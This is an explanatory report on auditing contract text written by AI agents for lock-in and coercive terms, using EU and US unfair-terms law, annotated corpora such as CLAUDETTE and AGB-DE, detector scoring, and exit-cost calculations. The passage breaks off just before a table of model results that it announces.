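# Detecting lock-in and coercive terms in text written by AI agents

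## What an unfair contract term is and how a program looks for one

An unfair contract term is a term in a standard contract that favours the company so heavily over the customer that it is legally unenforceable. Possible examples in the terms of service of websites and apps include terms that let the company close an account whenever it likes, change the service without giving a reason, or take every dispute to a court in its home city. Few customers read such documents, and those who do can only accept the whole text or go without the service. Since about 2017, researchers have been building clause detectors, programs that mark the sentences in a contract that may be unfair, so that lawyers and consumer organisations have less to read.

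Clause detectors, the programs that look for unfair terms, were built for contracts that companies write for consumers. AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks on someone's behalf with limited supervision, now write contract language too. An auditor checking this text may want to run a clause detector over it, chiefly to catch lock-in and coercive terms. Lock-in terms make leaving or switching harder or more expensive. Coercive terms get or keep someone's agreement through a penalty or threat, or by removing any practical way to refuse. Early detectors used the definition of unfairness in a 1993 European consumer law.

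### The test in Directive 93/13

The European Union's *Council Directive 93/13/EEC* (1993) covers contracts between a business and a consumer, defined as a natural person acting outside their trade or profession. Under article 3, a term is unfair if the parties did not negotiate it individually and it causes, contrary to the requirement of good faith, a significant imbalance in their rights and obligations, to the consumer's detriment.

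The condition about negotiation is the easiest to apply. A term was not negotiated if the business wrote it in advance and the consumer could not influence its substance. A business that claims a standard term was negotiated has to prove it. Imbalance is harder to assess. In *Policing Consumer Contract Terms under US and EU Law*, Rieländer (2025) writes that the EU's Court of Justice has mainly told national courts to compare the term with the legal rules that would apply without it. To assess good faith, the Court has sometimes asked whether a fair-dealing business could reasonably assume that the consumer would have accepted the term in individual negotiations. Rieländer doubts that this helps much, because a judge can hardly know what a consumer would have accepted in a hypothetical negotiation, and a consumer who does not know the law might accept a bad term even face to face.

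Article 4 adds two rules that matter for software. First, a court judging a term must consider all the circumstances in which the parties made the contract, and all its other terms. Second, the test does not cover the main subject of the contract or the adequacy of the price, as long as the wording is plain. For example, a high price does not make a gym membership unfair, but a disproportionate penalty for cancelling it may be unfair.

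An annex to the Directive gives seventeen kinds of term that may be unfair. Several are close to lock-in:

- automatic renewal of a fixed-term contract when the deadline for objecting is unreasonably early;
- a disproportionately high payment from a consumer who fails to meet an obligation;
- a right for the business to keep the consumer's money if the consumer withdraws, with no equivalent compensation if the business does;
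- terms that bind the consumer irrevocably without any real chance to read them first.

Others concern limits on liability, one-sided changes to the contract and obstacles to legal action. The list is only indicative, so a court can find a listed term fair or an unlisted term unfair. The Court of Justice has held that member states need not write the list into their own law, but Rieländer notes that the Court also treats it as an essential element in a judge's assessment. Lagioia, Jabłonowska and colleagues (2022), in *AI in Search of Unfairness in Consumer Contracts*, call it a "grey" list and note that the EU has no blacklist of terms that are always unfair. Some countries have their own blacklists. For most clauses, a programmer therefore has no official list that settles whether the clause is unfair.

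An unfair term does not bind the consumer, but the rest of the contract stands if it can survive without the term. The Court of Justice treats the term as if it had never existed, so the consumer can reclaim money the business took under it. Judges may not reduce an excessive term to the most the law would have allowed, because a business could then overreach at no risk. A business that writes an excessive damages clause can therefore end up with no damages. Judges may replace the term with a rule from ordinary law only if the whole contract would otherwise fail and that would hurt the consumer.

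This test looks likely to survive the Digital Fairness Act, which the European Commission proposed on 11 November 2026. According to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), the package would repeal the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive and amend the Consumer Rights and ePrivacy Directives. The blog does not list Directive 93/13 among the laws to be repealed or amended. Parliament and the member states' governments have yet to take positions on the proposal.

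### Who brings the challenge

There are two ways to get a ruling on whether a term is fair. In individual control, a judge decides whether a term is fair in a court case between a consumer and a business over their contract. The judge must raise the question even if the consumer has not, since many consumers do not know their rights. But most consumers never go to court, so the Directive also requires abstract control, in which a consumer organisation or agency asks a court or authority to rule on terms that a business uses generally, even if the terms have not yet harmed a customer.

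The sums involved show why consumers need an organisation behind them. In *RWE Vertrieb*, one of the cases that the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Unfair Terms* (2023) summarises, a German gas supplier had reserved the right to change its prices unilaterally. A regional consumer association sued on behalf of 25 customers to recover what they had paid after four price increases. The claim came to €16,128.63, or about €645 a customer, which few people would go to court over alone. (The association was pursuing actual customers' money, so the case falls somewhere between the two routes.)

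Since a 2019 amendment, the European Union has also required member states to provide for penalties, including fines, for unfair terms. When authorities act together across borders, the maximum fine must be at least 4% of a business's turnover in the countries concerned. But states may limit penalties to blacklisted terms and to businesses that keep using a term after a final ruling against it.

American law starts from freedom of contract and relies on a doctrine called unconscionability to limit unfair terms. Section 2-302 of New York's Uniform Commercial Code (New York State Senate, *Unconscionable Contract or Clause*) allows a court to refuse to enforce an unconscionable clause or to limit it enough to avoid an unconscionable result. European judges may not trim a clause in this way. American courts look for unreasonably one-sided content and for a defect in the bargaining, such as unfair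 surprise or a lack of meaningful choice, and more of one can make up for less of the other. The American Law Institute, a body of lawyers that summarises case law, adopted a restatement of consumer contract law in 2024 that includes excessive early-termination fees among its examples of unconscionable terms. McCoy (2025) writes that in practice courts have been reluctant to strike terms down on this ground, and that many consumers never reach a court because their contracts send them to arbitration and bar class actions. A European label of "unfair" therefore does not reliably predict how an American judge would rule.

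### The part of the work that software takes over

*The Empire Strikes Back* (Micklitz, Palka and Panagis, 2017) argues that software could take over part of abstract control. It divides the lawyer's work before a case into four steps: finding and choosing the documents, searching them for suspect clauses, assessing whether those clauses are legally unfair, and drafting the case file and starting proceedings. Clause detectors automate only the search, so the lawyer still makes the legal assessment. *CLAUDETTE* (Lippi, Palka and colleagues, 2018), which presents a detector for online terms of service, describes the aim as letting a senior lawyer concentrate on the clauses the program has picked out.

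That division of labour is why the output is a list of *potentially* unfair clauses. Lippi and colleagues give two reasons for the word. First, only a competent institution, such as a court, can settle that a clause is unfair, and for many common clauses no such ruling exists, so a lawyer would have to argue the point and might lose. Second, unfairness can depend on facts outside the clause. For example, a clause that lets either side end the contract at any time looks even-handed, but it may be unfair if the customer would lose purchased apps or an email address when the company ends the contract.

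A program looks for unfair terms by classifying sentences. It splits the contract into sentences and labels each one positive if it contains a potentially unfair clause and negative if it does not. For example, "the Services may change from time to time, at our discretion", from Twitter's old terms, is positive. A trained detector learns to assign these labels from sentences that lawyers have labelled. Another classifier can then sort the positive sentences into categories such as unilateral change or limitation of liability.

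Working sentence by sentence makes the problem manageable, but article 4 requires a judge to read a term together with all the others. Dropbox's terms, as Lippi and colleagues quote them, sent disputes to the courts of San Francisco County. The next paragraph exempted people in countries, including EU members, whose law lets consumers sue at home. The first passage is clearly unfair when read alone, and the lawyers labelled it that way, but the exemption removes most of the unfairness for a European customer. Lippi and colleagues recognised this difficulty and left the use of context to future work. They also tested classifiers that label a document's sentences as a sequence, partly because an unfair clause often runs over several sentences.

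### How to score a detector

Suppose lawyers have labelled 1,000 sentences, 100 of them as unfair, and a detector produces these counts:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfair according to the labels | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Fair according to the labels | 45 | 855 | 900 |
| Total | 125 | 875 | 1,000 |

*Recall* is the share of unfair sentences that the detector flags (80 of 100, or 80%). *Precision* is the share of flagged sentences that are labeled unfair (80 of 125, or 64%). The *false alarm rate* is the share of fair sentences that the detector flags (45 of 900, or 5%). The *base rate* is the share of all sentences that are unfair (100 of 1,000, or 10%).

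Accuracy is of little use on such data because a program that flagged nothing would be right 900 times in 1,000. Researchers usually report *F1* instead, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which is 2 × 0.64 × 0.80 / (0.64 + 0.80), or about 0.71. The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two numbers, so a program that flagged every sentence, with perfect recall and 10% precision, would have an F1 of only 0.18.

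Recall and the false alarm rate each describe the detector's behaviour on one kind of sentence. Precision depends also on how many unfair sentences there are to find. With *r* for recall, *f* for the false alarm rate and *b* for the base rate,

precision = r·b / (r·b + f·(1 − b))

The product r·b is the share of all sentences that are unfair and flagged, and f·(1 − b) is the share that are fair and flagged. With the counts above, the formula gives 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.045), or 64% again.

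Base rates vary a lot among real contracts. Lippi and colleagues found 1,032 positive sentences among 12,011 in fifty contracts, or 8.6%, with a range from 3.3% in Microsoft's terms to 16.2% in those of the caller-identification app TrueCaller. If the detector in the example kept the same recall and false alarm rate, its precision would be about 35% on Microsoft's terms and 76% on TrueCaller's. In text with one unfair sentence in a hundred, its precision would fall to 14%, and an auditor would read about six false alarms for every real find. Precision measured on one collection of contracts therefore can't be assumed to hold for an agent's output.

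Even routine data cleaning changes the share of positive sentences. When Lippi and colleagues dropped fragments shorter than five words, the same 1,032 positives made up 11.0% of the remaining 9,414 sentences. Lagioia and colleagues describe a later collection of 100 contracts in which 2,346 of 21,063 sentences (11.1%) are positive.

When a detector handles several categories of clause, micro-F1 pools all its decisions into one score, so the common categories affect it most. Macro-F1 scores each category separately and averages the scores equally. In Lippi and colleagues' collection, the 44 arbitration clauses would therefore count as much as the 296 limitation of liability clauses.

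"Macro" can also mean averaging over documents rather than categories, as Lippi and colleagues did in their main detection results. The precision of a baseline that flags every sentence should equal the base rate, 11.0%, but theirs came out at 12.3% because a short contract full of unfair clauses counted as much as a long one with few.

### What counts as an agent's output

For an auditor, an agent's output is anything the agent writes that may bind or steer someone. Suppose a gym uses an AI agent in its office. The agent writes a contract draft with a clause that renews a membership for a year unless the member objects ninety days before it ends. It negotiates a deal with a supplier of exercise machines, agreeing to buy from nobody else for three years in return for a discount. It makes a promise in a chat, telling a member who wants to leave that she can pause her payments free of charge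 if she stays until spring. It also writes sign-up and cancellation text, such as the website's cancellation page, where the button for leaving reads "Give up my discount for good".

Only the renewal clause closely resembles the sentences on which Lippi and colleagues trained their classifiers. The Directive doesn't cover the supply deal, because no consumer is involved and article 3 exempts individually negotiated terms. The button creates no right or obligation that a court could weigh. The promise in the chat may matter most because of how another document treats it. The Directive's annex includes terms that limit a business's duty to honour commitments made by its agents, which in 1993 meant human agents. If the gym's standard terms release it from whatever its chat agent promises, the sentence to flag is in those terms, and a detector that reads only the chat will miss it.

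## Deciding what counts as lock-in and coercion

The gym's renewal clause, its exclusive supply deal and its cancellation button all make it harder for someone to leave. Two reviewers asked to mark "lock-in" and "coercion" in them would probably mark different things. An auditor therefore needs to look for features that a reader or a program can check against the text, and to record a number wherever the text gives one.

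Lock-in can require a customer to spend money, spend time or give something up in order to leave. A term is coercive if it contains a penalty or a threat, or leaves someone no practical way to refuse. This definition is much broader than duress, the legal doctrine that lets someone escape a contract made under an improper threat, and most terms an auditor would call coercive fall far short of duress.

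### Features to look for

Seven features cover most lock-in:

- a minimum term, which stops the customer leaving before a set date without paying (record the months);
- automatic renewal, which extends the contract unless the customer objects (record the length of the extension);
- a notice window, meaning a deadline for objecting or cancelling (record the days);
- an exit fee, including money the company keeps when the customer leaves (record the amount or the formula);
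- exclusivity, which bars the customer from dealing with competitors (record how long it lasts);
- limits on taking data out, such as a short retrieval period, a charge or an unusable format;
- loss of purchased content, such as apps, credit or reward points that disappear with the account.

A single sentence can contain several of these terms, which need separate labels because they vary independently. *ContractEval* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025), a test of language models on commercial contracts, quotes a contract that "shall automatically renew for consecutive periods of two (2) years each". That sentence has a renewal and a length but no notice window, which may be in the next sentence or missing from the contract. *Harmful Terms and Where to Find Them* (Tsai, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2025) quotes an unexpected exit fee from the digital wallet Neteller, whose terms let it keep charging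 for managing an inactive account after the customer had closed it.

Lock-in can come from a missing clause. For example, a three-year contract locks the customer in if it gives them no right to end it early. A classifier that reads one sentence at a time can't detect this omission, so the auditor has to check the whole document for an exit right.

Four features cover the common forms of coercion:

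- assent by mere use, where visiting a site or continuing to use a service counts as agreeing to its terms;
- a penalty for refusal, where saying no to new terms, an upgrade or an offer costs the person something;
- a waiver of court, where the customer gives up the right to sue, to join a class action or to rely on a legal protection;
- a threat to withdraw something already paid for unless the customer does what the company wants.

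The two lists overlap. An exit fee is a penalty that keeps someone in a contract, so it could go under either heading. A workable rule is to label a feature lock-in if leaving triggers the loss, and coercion if refusing some further demand triggers it. For example, a gym that charges 100 for cancelling has an exit fee, while a gym that charges 100 to members who reject a new price list has a penalty for refusal. A sentence that does both should get both labels. The button that reads "Give up my discount for good" is harder to label, because it may state the consequence of leaving or may be pressure with no contract term behind it. The auditor can check whether the discount really ends for good.

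### Where existing labels cover the features

Building a new label set is expensive, so it makes sense to check first how much three existing ones cover. *Is It Worth Using LLMs for Unfair Clause Detection* (Panarelli, Galassi and colleagues, 2025) defines the nine categories of CLAUDETTE, a collection of online terms of service that lawyers labelled for unfairness. *CUAD* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2021) lists 41 kinds of clause that lawyers look for when they review commercial contracts. Tsai and colleagues drew 22 types of unfavourable financial term, plus a catch-all for other legal terms, from the conditions of 8,979 shopping websites. "Partly" in the table means that the label catches some cases of the feature or something close to it.

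| Feature | CLAUDETTE | CUAD | Tsai and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum term | None | Partly: Expiration Date, Minimum Commitment, Termination for Convenience | Partly: Strict No Cancellation Policy |
| Automatic renewal | None | Renewal Term | Partly: Immediate Automatic Subscription, Automatic Subscription after Free Trial |
| Notice window | None | Notice to Terminate Renewal | None |
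| Exit fee | None | Liquidated Damages | Cancellation Fee or Penalty, Non-Refundable Subscription Fee |
| Exclusivity | None | Exclusivity, Non-Compete | None |
| Limits on taking data out | None | Partly: Post-Termination Services | None |
| Loss of purchased content | Partly: content removal | None | Digital Currency, Reward, Money Seizure on Termination or Account Closure |
| Assent by mere use | Contract by using, privacy included | None | Partly: Immediate Automatic Subscription |
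| Penalty for refusal | None | None | None |
| Waiver of court | Arbitration; partly: jurisdiction | Partly: Covenant Not to Sue | Forced Waiver of Class Action Rights, Forced Waiver of Legal Protections |
| Threat to withdraw something paid for | Partly: unilateral termination, content removal | None | Partly: seizure on inactivity, Account Recovery Fee |

CLAUDETTE has no label for six of the seven lock-in features and only a partial one for the seventh. Its label names can mislead an auditor looking for lock-in. The corpus contains 624 unilateral termination clauses, but that category covers the company's right to suspend or end the service and excludes clauses that stop the customer from leaving. The content removal category mentions in-app purchases, but it also covers only removal by the company.

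CUAD covers lock-in far better, because a business buying another business wants to know what it will be tied to. Its Exclusivity label includes a commitment to buy all of one's requirements from one party, which describes the gym's deal for exercise machines. Its Liquidated Damages label includes termination fees. But a CUAD label shows only that a clause is present, not whether it is unfair. Termination for Convenience marks a right to leave, so in a lock-in audit its absence is the worrying result. Covenant Not to Sue covers only clauses that bar challenges to the other side's intellectual property or claims unrelated to the contract. No CUAD label covers a clause that sends disputes about the contract itself to arbitration.

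The types of terms that Tsai and colleagues define come closest to what a shopper would complain about. But their two subscription types describe how a subscription starts, through a purchase or a free trial, so an ordinary annual renewal that a customer knowingly signed up to does not clearly belong in either. Their waiver types cover more than arbitration, including a waiver of section 1542 of the California Civil Code, which protects people from unknowingly giving up claims they haven't yet discovered. They found this waiver on 152 of 7,225 popular sites.

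None of the three sets has a label for penalizing refusal. This may be because all three groups worked from standing contracts, while such penalties tend to appear when one side makes a demand during the relationship. An agent that negotiates or answers customers could write one at any time, so the auditor will have to create this label.

### A missing label is different from a missed clause

If a detector trained on CLAUDETTE doesn't flag the renewal clause in the gym's draft, it is correct by CLAUDETTE's labels. The corpus has no category for renewal, and Panarelli and colleagues put sentences unrelated to its nine categories in the same "fair" group as clearly fair clauses. Of the 37,895 sentences, 34,339 are unrelated to any category. Any renewal clauses or exit fees among them train the classifier not to flag similar terms.

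The published scores do not show this coverage gap. The detector in the earlier example flagged 80 of 100 unfair sentences. Suppose the same text also contains 20 sentences with renewal terms, notice windows and exit fees, and the detector flags none of them. Its recall on the CLAUDETTE labels is still 80%, but its recall on everything the auditor wanted to find is 80 out of 120, or 67%.

When a detector misses a sentence, the auditor can ask whether a careful lawyer following the original guidelines would have marked it unfair. If so, the detector made an error, and a lower threshold or more training data might fix it. If not, the labels have a gap that only a new label will fix, and training on more contracts labelled the old way could make the problem worse.

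A flag can also hide a gap in what the detector catches. If a renewal sentence also lets the gym raise its price, the detector may flag it as a unilateral change. The auditor then sees the sentence, but for a reason unrelated to renewal, and the detector will miss the next renewal clause without a price change. Testing with sentences that contain only one feature avoids this.

### Working out what it costs to leave

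Labels show that a feature is present. For lock-in, the auditor also wants to know how much it costs, and this often takes only arithmetic. If *p* is the monthly price, *m* the number of months the customer must still pay for after deciding to leave, *F* the exit fee and *L* the value of anything the customer loses, then

exit cost = p·m + F + L

Suppose a 12-month plan charges 40 a month and the fees are payable for the whole term. A customer who wants to leave after month 3 owes the remaining nine months' fees, so the exit cost is 9 × 40 = 360. The table compares this with other clauses for the same plan, for customers who decide to leave after month 3 or month 10, assuming that *L* is zero and each customer picks the cheapest way out.

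| What the contract provides | Leaves after month 3 | Leaves after month 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Fees for all twelve months, no renewal | 360 | 80 |
| Immediate exit on payment of a "cancellation penalty" of 100 | 100 | 80 |
| Two months' notice and a penalty of 100 for leaving early | 180 | 80 |
| Fees for all twelve months; renews for a year unless the customer objects 30 days before the end | 360 | 80 |
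| Fees for all twelve months; renews for a year unless the customer objects 90 days before the end | 360 | 560 |

The penalty of 100 equals two and a half months' fees. After month 10, paying for the last two months costs less than the penalty, so the penalty stops mattering. The renewal clause with a 90-day window starts to matter late in the term, because its deadline falls at about the end of month 9. A customer who decides to leave after month 10 has missed that deadline and owes the two remaining months plus another twelve, or 14 × 40 = 560.

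An agent could write that last clause pleasantly: "So you never lose your place, your membership continues for another year unless you let us know 90 days before it ends." The other clause might read "Members who cancel early shall pay a penalty of 100." The friendly clause can cost more than five times as much, though a reader going by tone would worry about the second. Changing the friendly clause's window from 90 days to 30 cuts the cost for the late leaver from 560 to 80 without changing the tone. The label should therefore record the number of days, and the auditor should calculate the cost for several leaving dates.

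The figures are the amounts the customer must pay, so they overstate the loss for a member who keeps using the gym and gets something for the money. They also leave out burdens that have no price in the contract, such as rebuilding years of training records that the gym won't export. If the member had also bought ten classes at 12 each and would forfeit them on leaving, *L* would increase by 120.

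### What current law gives an auditor

Three of the lock-in entries in the annex to the European Union's Directive 93/13, which is still in force, are relevant to the exit-cost calculation. Entry (d) covers money kept from a customer who withdraws, and an auditor can check whether the company has a matching obligation. Entry (e) covers disproportionate compensation from a consumer who *fails to fulfil an obligation*, so it fits a charge for breaking the contract better than a fee for using a contractual right to cancel. Entry (h) covers automatic extension, where the notice window matters more than the renewal itself.

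The entries relevant to coercion are (i), on terms the consumer could not read first, and (q), on obstacles to legal action. The annex has no entry for exclusivity or for exporting data, and it gives no numbers. A court would have to decide whether 90 days is "unreasonably early" for a one-year gym membership, so any threshold in a program is the auditor's choice.

The EU Data Act, by contrast, sets numerical limits that a program could check. It covers data processing services, chiefly cloud services, and protects both businesses and consumers. As published on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, the Act limits the notice a customer must give before switching to two months. The provider must then normally complete the move within 30 calendar days, or within seven months if it shows that 30 days is technically unfeasible. The customer must have at least 30 more days to retrieve data, and the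 contract must list everything the customer can take. If the plan at 40 a month were a cloud service, the customer would still pay about 120 in ordinary fees over two months' notice and a 30-day move.

Under EU rules, cloud providers may currently charge no more than the direct cost of a switch, and from 12 January 2027 they may charge nothing for the switching process. Nordqvist (2026) points out in *EU cloud switching fees end in January* that customers may still have to pay ordinary service fees, charges for moving data while they use two services in parallel, and their own migration costs. Services built mostly to one customer's specifications are exempt from the ban on charges.

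Early termination penalties are different from switching charges, and a detector that reacts to the word "fee" will confuse the two. The EU Data Act requires providers to disclose these penalties before the customer signs, but it does not ban them. Lawyers disagree about how the Act affects fixed-term contracts. DLA Piper (2025), a law firm, reads it as giving customers a right to terminate regardless of any agreed minimum period, with a penalty if the provider disclosed one. Greenberg Traurig's *EU Digital Omnibus Package Proposes Amendments to Data Act* leaves open whether customers may end the contract early or only have their data moved. On the second reading, someone who switches after month 3 of a 12-month cloud plan could still owe the full 12 months' fees.

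The Digital Omnibus, a pending package of changes to EU digital law, would settle part of this. The Council's draft, as Greenberg Traurig describes it, expressly allows proportionate early termination penalties in fixed-term contracts, but does not specify how these relate to fees otherwise owed when a switch ends the contract. It would also exempt some providers, including smaller ones outside cloud infrastructure, from most switching duties under contracts made on or before 12 September 2025. The member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). Talks with Parliament and the Commission come next, White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. Parliament's work has stalled at least once over divisions in its largest group, according to *Digital Omnibus*, an article from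 the Swedish employers' confederation, Svenskt Näringsliv. The existing rules, including the January deadline, therefore still apply as of early December 2026.

American law has no equivalent list of suspect terms. The Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act of 2010 requires online sellers of automatically renewing subscriptions to disclose the terms, obtain express informed consent and provide a simple way to stop the charges. A "click-to-cancel" rule from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer protection agency, would have also required sellers to make cancelling as easy as signing up, but a federal appeals court struck it down in July 2025. States also have their own renewal laws. An auditor with American customers needs to look up the federal and state rules in force on the day of the audit before putting any limit into a program.

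The general ban on unfair practices in section 5 of the FTC Act underlies the specific rules. Tsai and colleagues used this ban to build their types. A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury, consumers cannot reasonably avoid the injury, and benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh it.

### When lock-in buys a lower price

Some people choose to be locked in because they get a better price. A gym that can count on a year's fees may charge less, and a supplier may give a discount for three years of exclusive orders. A detector that flags every minimum term would also flag bargains that both sides understood.

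The objection is partly right. Suppose the gym also offers a monthly plan at 55 that members can leave at any time. A member who stays all year pays 660 on the monthly plan and 480 on the fixed one, so the commitment saves 180, but a member who leaves after month 3 pays 165 on the monthly plan and still owes the full 480 on the fixed one. The fixed plan is cheaper for anyone who stays at least nine months. It's a reasonable choice for someone who expects to stay that long, even though the exit cost after month 3 is still 360.

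In European law, the Directive's recitals also tell a court assessing good faith to consider whether the consumer had an inducement to agree to the term. They allow the court to take the price into account when judging other terms.

Existing labels mostly ignore what customers get in return for accepting a term. Tsai and colleagues give an example of a cancellation fee that begins "Some Bookings can't be canceled for free", but travellers often choose such bookings because they are cheaper. Tsai and colleagues acknowledge that the severity of a term depends on context, which they leave to future research. CLAUDETTE is even stricter for some categories. All 506 of its unilateral change clauses count as unfair, whatever the customer got in return.

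A label scheme can allow for fair exchange by separating the description of a term from the judgement of it. The first label records the feature and its numbers, for instance a minimum term of 12 months with an exit cost of 360 after month 3. The auditor then records whether the customer saw the restriction before agreeing, and whether they could have bought the same service without it and at what price. Nobody decides whether the term is potentially unfair until these facts are recorded.

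Under this scheme, the gym's fixed plan is a lock-in term but probably not an unfair one, provided the monthly plan is a real offer and its price isn't inflated to make the fixed plan look cheap. By contrast, Tsai and colleagues describe a website that advertised a free gadget. Its terms signed buyers up to a fitness app at $86 a month, and the payment page did not mention the subscription. The buyers had not agreed to an exchange, because they did not know what they were giving.

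An auditor should judge the renewal separately, even when the first year was a fair deal. The member accepted twelve months in return for saving 180. If the gym then holds her for a second year because she missed a 90-day deadline, the original discount is a weak justification, especially if the price goes up. A sentence classifier can't assess this from the renewal clause alone, because the monthly price may be on the website and the first-year discount in a chat. The auditor has to collect those documents along with the contract.

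## Contracts labelled by lawyers, and what the labels mean

Clause detectors learn what counts as unfair from an annotated corpus, which is a collection of contracts with labelled clauses. A team picks the contracts, splits them into sentences or clauses, and writes guidelines for lawyers to follow when labelling them. Researchers then train a detector on some of the contracts and test it on the others, treating the labels as correct in both steps. If the guidelines contain a questionable rule, the detector learns that rule and scores well for following it. Before running a detector on an agent's drafts, an auditor should therefore know who labelled the training contracts, what rules they used, and how often they disagreed.

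### CLAUDETTE, from 50 contracts to 142

The CLAUDETTE corpus started in 2017 with 20 contracts, and Lippi and colleagues extended it to 50. They chose online platforms by number of users, global relevance and age, and took the latest version of each contract offered to European customers. Researchers have since expanded the corpus twice.

| Version | Contracts | Sentences | Unfair sentences | Share unfair |
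|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lippi and colleagues | 50 | 12,011 | 1,032 | 8.6% |
| Ruggeri and colleagues | 100 | 21,063 | 2,346 | 11.1% |
| Panarelli and colleagues | 142 | 37,895 | 3,049 | 8.0% |

The share depends partly on which contracts the team added and how it treated short fragments, so its changes don't show that companies' terms got worse and then better.

*Memory networks for consumer protection* (Ruggeri, Lagioia and colleagues, 2020) describes the 100-contract version, for which four legal experts collected and analysed terms over eighteen months. For five categories, the experts also wrote down the reasons a clause might be unfair, such as a termination clause not stating the grounds for termination. They left out the other three categories as too easy, since almost every clause in them was unfair for the same reason.

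Every label in CLAUDETTE includes a grade: 1 for clearly fair, 2 for potentially unfair and 3 for clearly unfair. The grade depends partly on how harsh the clause is and partly on how settled the law is. A clause that makes customers sue far from home gets a 3, because the EU's Court of Justice has ruled against such clauses. A clause that treats merely using a service as accepting its terms always gets a 2, because lawyers have a good argument against it but the Court had never assessed one. Dropbox's termination clause gets a 2 because it lists the grounds for closing an account, while Academia.edu's gets a 3 because it lets the company end the service "at any time and without prior notice".

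Detectors usually ignore this difference. *When Does Pretraining Help?* (2021), a study of language models on legal tasks, describes merging grades 2 and 3 into one positive class, and Panarelli and colleagues do the same. Suppose the gym's termination clause lets it expel a member without a reason, and an agent rewrites the clause to require one of three stated reasons. The clause has improved from a 3 to a 2, but the correct output for the detector is still "unfair", so an auditor using it to compare the two drafts would see no progress.

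### When the topic settles the label

In the 142-contract version, most categories contain no fair clauses at all.

| Category | Clauses | Labelled unfair |
|---|---|---|
| Limitation of liability | 1,072 | 971 |
| Unilateral termination | 624 | 624 |
| Unilateral change | 506 | 506 |
| Contract by using | 370 | 370 |
| Content removal | 261 | 261 |
| Choice of law | 225 | 192 |
| Jurisdiction | 218 | 180 |
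| Arbitration | 165 | 156 |
| Privacy included | 115 | 115 |
| Total | 3,556 | 3,375 |

(The total of 3,375 is higher than the 3,049 unfair sentences, apparently because one sentence can have several labels.)

A program that recognised all nine topics perfectly and called every clause on them unfair would find all 3,375 unfair clauses and wrongly flag only 181 fair ones. It would score 95% precision and an F1 of 0.97 without ever assessing whether a clause is fair.

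Recognising the topic can take some legal understanding, since a few definitions contain part of the judgement. "Contract by using", for instance, covers only acceptance without even a click. But a detector can do very well on CLAUDETTE without learning to tell a reasonable clause from an unreasonable one. *LegalBench* (2023), a collection of legal tests for language models, leaves out fairness and tests only whether a model can identify which of eight categories a clause belongs to.

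This matters when an agent writes moderate terms. Suppose the gym's agent drafts: "We may move a class to another time if we give you two months' notice, and you may then leave without charge." Many members would find that reasonable, but under the CLAUDETTE guidelines it is unfair because it is a unilateral change.

### Labels that depend on other sentences

The annotators graded each paragraph separately, so they gave the Dropbox clause about courts in San Francisco a 3 and the exemption after it a 1. A detector that read the two together and decided that a European customer had little to worry about would be scored as missing an unfair clause.

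In DeviantArt's terms, by contrast, one clause binds anyone who uses the service, and another makes the privacy policy part of the terms. Panarelli and colleagues point out that the unfairness comes from the combination, because a visitor agrees to the company's use of personal data simply by visiting. Under their guidelines, making the privacy policy part of the terms is unfair if a contract-by-using clause comes before it. A program that reads one sentence at a time can't check that condition and can only guess from the wording.

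A single sentence can have conflicting grades. The game company Rovio reserved the right to choose between the customer's home courts and arbitration in Helsinki, and the annotators gave that sentence a 1 for jurisdiction and a 3 for arbitration.

### How closely the CLAUDETTE annotators agreed

The three annotators of the first fifty contracts worked together too closely for anyone to measure their agreement. They also corrected some labels after looking at the errors of early classifiers. This probably removed some mistakes, but it would have missed any that the lawyers and the classifiers both made, and the corrected labels may slightly favour those classifiers.

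Lippi and colleagues therefore had two annotators study the final guidelines and label ten more contracts independently, including those of Groupon, Slack and Ryanair. The result was a Cohen's kappa of 0.871. Kappa measures agreement beyond what chance would produce. If *p* is the share of cases on which two people agree and *c* the share on which they would agree by chance,

kappa = (p − c) / (1 − c)

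If each annotator called 10% of the sentences unfair, they would agree by chance on 82% of the sentences (0.1² + 0.9²). A kappa of 0.871 would then mean that they agreed on about 98%.

That high figure shows that trained people can apply these guidelines consistently, but not that a court would agree with them. The guidelines also make agreement easier by settling many questions in advance. For example, once two annotators have spotted a change clause, they have no room to disagree about whether it is unfair.

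### German lawyers judging one clause at a time

*AGB-DE* (Braun and Matthes, 2024) is a German corpus of 93 standard contracts from businesses such as online shops, gyms and telephone companies. Five qualified lawyers from two consumer organisations collected the contracts and gave each clause a topic. They then judged separately whether a consumer living in Germany could successfully challenge the clause in court, and if so, labelled it potentially void.

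A clause in this corpus is a section of a contract, about three sentences long on average. The lawyers labelled 179 of the 3,764 clauses (4.8%) as potentially void. Collecting and labelling the data cost about €110,000, or €29 per clause and more than €600 per potentially void clause.

At the start, one lawyer from each organisation labelled the same small set of clauses, and they agreed on 76% of the legal assessments. All their disagreements were about how to interpret laws or court rulings, not what a contract meant, and many came from deliberately vague laws. The German Civil Code, for example, forbids "unreasonably long payment deadlines", but what counts as reasonable has changed since the 1970s, when letters and bank transfers took days.

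The lawyers discussed these cases and added agreed interpretations to the guidelines. They also agreed to choose the interpretation that favours the consumer in doubtful cases, such as when courts had ruled differently. After that, only one lawyer labelled each clause, because a second opinion would have cost too much. Braun and Matthes therefore have no measure of agreement between lawyers for the finished corpus.

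CLAUDETTE's 0.871 is a kappa, whereas 76% agreement on a yes-or-no label means a kappa of at most about 0.55, and much less if both lawyers found most clauses valid. The two figures also come from different stages, since the German lawyers had not yet agreed on their guidelines. Still, 24% is a lot of disagreement for a corpus in which only 4.8% of clauses ended up void. Two lawyers who each marked 4.8% of the clauses void could disagree on at most 9.6%. Either the trial clauses were unusually contentious or at least one lawyer marked far more than 4.8% of them void.

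### What models made of the German clauses

Braun and Matthes tested how well five models could find the void clauses. The simplest was a support vector machine (SVM), which classified clauses by their word frequencies. They fine-tuned three language models by training them further on the labelled clauses, and gave GPT-3.5 only a prompt.

The full test set has 755 clauses, of which 37 are void. Because void clauses are rare, Braun and Matthes also made a smaller version of the corpus with at most 100 clauses for each combination of topic and validity. That left 345 test clauses, including the same 37 void ones. The table gives precision, recall and F1, in that order.

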